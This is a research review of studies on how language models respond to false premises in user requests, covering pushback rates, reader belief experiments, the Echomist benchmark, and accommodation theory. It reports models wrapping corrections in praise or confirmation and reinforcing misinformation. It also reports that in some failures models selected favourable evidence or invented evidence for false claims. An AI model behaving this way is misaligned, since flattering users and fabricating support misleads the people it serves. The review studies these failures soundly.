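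Each model received each statement in two kinds of request. One asked directly whether the statement was true. The other asked for sources related to it, and came from either a student preparing for an exam, who wanted search terms or resources, or a professor, who wanted academic papers. Some students attributed the statement to a textbook, a teacher, a friend or the internet, and some professors attributed it to their own research, a colleague, a friend or the internet.

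The seven models were GPT-5.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, two sizes of Qwen 3.5, Gemma 4 E4B, Mistral Small 4 and Aya Expanse 32B. Another model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, then labeled four kinds of phrase in their replies:

| Label | Example |
|---|---|
| Explicit refutation | "is false" |
| Indirect pushback | "is increasingly viewed as an oversimplification" |
| Praise | "excellent and insightful" |
| Confirmation | "validates your finding" |

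Native speakers checked the method on 200 lines in each language. They agreed well with one another and somewhat less well with Gemini, which had the most trouble with indirect pushback.

These labels don't cover every correction. If a model told the student to search for "11-year solar cycle" and didn't comment on the hundred years, the reply would count as having no pushback. An attentive student could still learn the right number, but many would probably miss it.

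### Corrections surrounded by agreement

The models pushed back in 65.3 percent of their replies to requests for sources. About 45 percent of the replies with pushback (29.4 percent of all replies) also affirmed the statement with praise or confirmation, usually at the start. Gemini 2.5 Pro mixed pushback and affirmation in 60.1 percent of its replies. Typically, fewer than half of the replies that pushed back contained an explicit refutation.

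Most of the models pushed back more often when asked to check the same statements, and the two Qwen models had the smallest gap. Models in PhantomBench similarly did better when asked whether an invented term exists than when asked what it means.

Models also tended to explicitly refute users who claimed to be students more often than those who claimed to be professors, and they pushed back less when the user cited a textbook than when the user cited a friend. Trusting a textbook over a friend makes less sense for a model that identifies the same claim as false when asked directly than for someone who can't judge the claim.

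Language also affected how models objected. In Hindi, Chinese and Yoruba, most replies that pushed back did so only indirectly. A pushback rate measured in English may therefore be a poor guide to how clearly a model corrects people in other languages.

The requests are realistic, but the statements are constructed errors. Exam writers choose wrong answers to tempt students who don't know the material, so some of the statements probably match real mistakes. Others, such as one that puts Beijing in Japan, match nobody's beliefs. The experiment is good evidence that a model's response to an error depends on what the user asks for, since only the request changes. There is little reason to think this would be different for natural misconceptions. But the 65.3 percent figure doesn't estimate how often models correct natural misconceptions, because models may be less able to recognize those as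 false, even when asked.

### What readers came away believing

To test how these replies affect readers, the researchers recruited 100 speakers each of English, German and Chinese. For each of five false statements, participants rated its accuracy from 1 to 5, read a model's reply to a student who had asked about it, and rated the statement again. To hide the purpose of the study, the researchers also asked them to pick the three best search terms from each reply.

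The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of four types of reply: one that explicitly refuted the statement, one that pushed back only indirectly, one that affirmed it and then pushed back indirectly, or one that only affirmed it. Among English and German speakers, only explicit refutation reliably reduced belief in the statements. Even after explicit refutation, English speakers rated the false statements as inaccurate only 46.7 percent of the time, and German speakers 43.8 percent. After indirect pushback, both figures were just under 29 percent.

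Of every 100 replies, 65 push back. If all 65 were explicit refutations and every reader responded as the English speakers did, only about 30 of the 100 users would receive a correction and then rate the statement as inaccurate. The true number is probably lower, since most of the pushback is less clear than an explicit refutation.

The Chinese results don't fit this pattern. Chinese speakers' ratings changed reliably only after replies that affirmed the statement and then pushed back indirectly. This could reflect a difference in how people read criticism, but each language had its own five statements and only about 25 people saw each type of reply, so it could also be due to the choice of statements or to chance.

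The models' replies averaged 46.7 lines, and only two or three of those lines contained pushback, which is where the paper gets its title. The correction's position alone can't explain why so many readers missed or dismissed it, because the researchers had chosen replies with the relevant phrases in the first fifth of the text. Participants were also looking for search terms, as a real student would be.

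Few of these participants had much reason to care about the statements, which were exam facts that somebody else had supposedly asked about. Ross, So and Lo (2026), in *Breaking Bad Financial Habits*, studied misconceptions that people actually held. American adults rated their agreement with ten financial misconceptions from −100 to 100, without knowing that they were misconceptions. One kind of misconception was that past performance reliably predicts the market. Each person then worked on the one they believed most strongly. In the second of three studies, the researchers assigned 785 people at random to four activities and kept 721 of them for the analysis:

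| Activity | Average belief, compared with the unrelated task | Share who became more convinced |
|---|---|---|
| An unrelated task | – | 10.8% |
| Writing down their reasons for the belief | No reliable difference | 19.6% |
| A chatbot with instructions only to discuss the belief | No reliable difference | 27.6% |
| A chatbot with instructions to correct the belief | 49 points lower | About 8% |

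A chatbot can weaken a real misconception, but one that merely engages with it can make some people more certain of it. A likely reason is that the model, GPT-4o, didn't reliably reject these misconceptions. When Ross and colleagues asked it to rate them, its average ratings for several indicated agreement.

The 49 points probably overstate the effect of the instruction to correct. Only the correcting chatbot held a conversation of several turns, and the researchers dropped people in that group who sent fewer than three relevant messages. They excluded 24 percent of that group in all, compared with 5 percent or less of the other groups. However, their first study also found a large drop in belief, and the drop was still present ten days later.

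The level of an explanation also matters. In the third study, people whose chatbot pitched its arguments below their level of financial knowledge changed their ratings by about 29 points less than people whose chatbot matched its arguments to their level.

### Misinformation that people really spread

*How to Protect Yourself from 5G Radiation?* (Guo, Xu and Ritter, 2025) introduces Echomist, a benchmark built from claims that are false or misleading, widely shared and potentially harmful. The researchers searched chatbot logs by keyword, read more than 26,000 conversations and found 309 suitable questions. They took another 222 from social media and had GPT-4 write 2,160 more about the same claims.

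About three-quarters of the 2,691 questions take the claim for granted. One user asks how far from a 5G tower to live to avoid its radiation. GPT-4 wrote another question about how schools should plan for "high-sugar days like Halloween", which assumes that sugar makes children hyperactive. The rest ask directly whether a claim is true.

Guo and colleagues estimate that about one in 500 random WildChat conversations involves misinformation, whereas Wang and colleagues found a false premise in about 13% of questions from the same source. The two figures measure different things, but the gap is so large that most false premises in chats are probably ordinary mistakes rather than circulating rumors.

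Fifteen models answered the questions, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet graded their replies from 1, for reinforcing the claim, to 5, for fully correcting it. When a question took the claim for granted, Llama 3.1 70B reinforced it 57 percent of the time, GPT-4 37.3 percent and OpenAI's o1, the best of the fifteen, 25.8 percent. Every model did much better when the question asked whether the claim was true. These models are old, but newer models showed the same gap with exam statements.

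Missing knowledge can't explain all of these failures. Llama 3.1 70B correctly answered 81.8 percent of multiple-choice questions about whether these claims and their true counterparts were true. But knowledge still matters. Models did worse on claims they were less certain about, and most reinforced more than 70 percent of claims that first appeared in 2025, few of which could have been in their training data.

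One of Echomist's comparisons bears on whether training transfers. Tulu 3, a variant of Llama 3.1 whose training included false-premise questions from other subjects, corrected the false claims in Echomist more often than Meta's own version did, by over 12 percent. This is encouraging because people believe these claims. However, the two versions differ in much more than those questions, including their safety training, and the false-premise questions weren't necessarily nonsense.

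Guo and colleagues also tried two remedies. One had the model decide whether a question contained misinformation and, if it did, warned the model before it answered. The other searched the web for evidence. The remedies improved GPT-4's results by 13.4 and 15.7 percent, and the researchers judged that models still did reasonably well on questions with true premises. But with either remedy, more than half of the replies to false premises got one of the two lowest grades.

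### What a conversation treats as settled

Guo and colleagues compared different wordings of the same claims and found that models did worst on questions that relied on a claim without stating it, spreading the misinformation in about 60 percent of their replies. In *Accommodation and epistemic vigilance*, Cheng, Hawkins and Jurafsky (2026) offer the explanation that models by default go along with whatever a conversation treats as already agreed, and don't check it carefully enough.

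People also let false assumptions pass. In *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know*, Lachenmaier, Sieker and Zarrieß (2025) imagine that Peter asks Mary how old the king of France is. Mary knows that France has no king, but correcting Peter would make him look foolish. If she says "65" to be polite, he will conclude that she also believes France has a king. Conversation would be exhausting if people questioned every assumption, so it is often reasonable to let a small one pass. But someone who asks a chatbot for information usually wants the correction.

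If this account is right, a model should respond mostly to the main point of a sentence rather than its background. Kim and Misra (2025), in *Hey, wait a minute*, tested this with 300 sentences such as "The librarian, who likes pasta, is famous!" The main point is that the librarian is famous, and the liking for pasta is an aside. For each sentence, they showed a model the main point and the aside separately and had it write ten replies to each. They then gave the model the full sentence and compared the probabilities it assigned to the two replies in each of the 100 possible pairs of a main-point reply and an aside reply.

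The ten small models Kim and Misra tested generally preferred replies to the main point. Part of this could be a preference for whatever came last, so they repeated the test with "likes pasta and is famous", where both parts are main points. The preference was weaker there. The preference for the main point was stronger in models trained to follow instructions than in the same models without that training, so making a model more helpful may also make it less likely to question background claims. None of the sentences was false, however, so the experiment doesn't show whether models miss errors.

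People say "wait a minute" to go back and challenge something in the background. When Kim and Misra put "Hey, wait a minute" at the start of the replies, the models' preference for the main point weakened but didn't disappear. As a remedy, Cheng and colleagues propose making a model begin its reply with "wait a minute". Models generate each word based on the words before it, so an objection becomes a natural way to continue.

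*Pushback in a Haystack* tested this on 500 requests for each model and language, in English and in translation. The intervention often increased pushback and reduced praise and confirmation. In some models, pushback rose to the rate they reached in English when asked to check the statement directly. Some of the gains came with more false challenges. The Qwen models, which pushed back most consistently, already wrote "wait" in over 95 percent of their reasoning traces, compared with 2.7 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

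Models sometimes argue for a false claim instead of just letting it pass, so accommodation can't be the whole explanation. Sathyanathan and colleagues found that in 43 percent of the 240 failures they read, the model's reasoning showed it selecting favorable evidence, omitting contrary evidence or misrepresenting facts. In about 12 percent it made up evidence, nearly always after the user had asked for an article or report supporting the claim. The researchers suspect that the models treat agreement as what the user wants, and making a model notice a false premise wouldn't change that.

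### Does obvious nonsense break the default?

People are less willing to accommodate an unlikely assumption. If a colleague says she has to take her dog to the vet, you accept that she has a dog, but if she says "penguin", you will probably ask about it. A model might likewise reject constructed nonsense but miss an ordinary misconception.

In *LLMs Struggle to Reject False Presuppositions when Misinformation Stakes are High*, Sieker, Lachenmaier and Zarrieß (2025) varied how plausible the false premise was. They wrote 1,104 questions in German, each of which falsely assumed that a politician had been active at another party's conference. Half of the questions described something normal, such as giving a speech, and half described something unlikely, such as putting on a magic show. The table shows the percentage of replies that rejected or accommodated the premise; the rest were too vague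 to classify.

| Model | Normal activity: rejected / accommodated | Unlikely activity: rejected / accommodated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 74 / 18 | 94 / 2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 11 / 58 | 20 / 43 |

GPT-4o almost never accommodated a premise when it was absurd. It also rejected 91 percent of the premises that paired Die Linke with the AfD, at the opposite end of German politics, but only 70 percent of those that paired Die Linke with the center-left SPD. Llama accommodated many premises however strange they were, and Mistral 7B rejected only 2 percent overall. Absurdity therefore makes some models less likely to accommodate a premise but not others, which is consistent with the very wide range of scores on BullshitBench.

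People make similar errors. *Do large language models resemble humans in language use?* (2023) describes earlier experiments in which many people failed to notice the mistake when a question called Snoopy, the dog from *Peanuts*, a cat, but were more likely to notice when it called him a mouse. A natural misconception is closer to the cat error because it sounds plausible.

Even the normal activities in Sieker and colleagues' test aren't natural misconceptions, since nobody believed the speeches had taken place. But the plausible and absurd premises share a subject and nearly all of their wording, and GPT-4o's rejection rate is 20 points lower for the plausible ones. A test made only of absurd premises would not have shown this difference.

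Training on nonsense could teach a model to object only when a premise sounds improbable, or to check background claims whether or not they sound improbable. Only the second behavior would help much with misconceptions. Researchers could tell the two apart by testing the model before and after training with two questions about each misconception, one that asks whether it is true and one that assumes it is. If the model had learned to check background claims, it should correct the misconception nearly as often when the question assumes it as when the question asks about it. Echomist has both kinds of question for each of its 216 claims.
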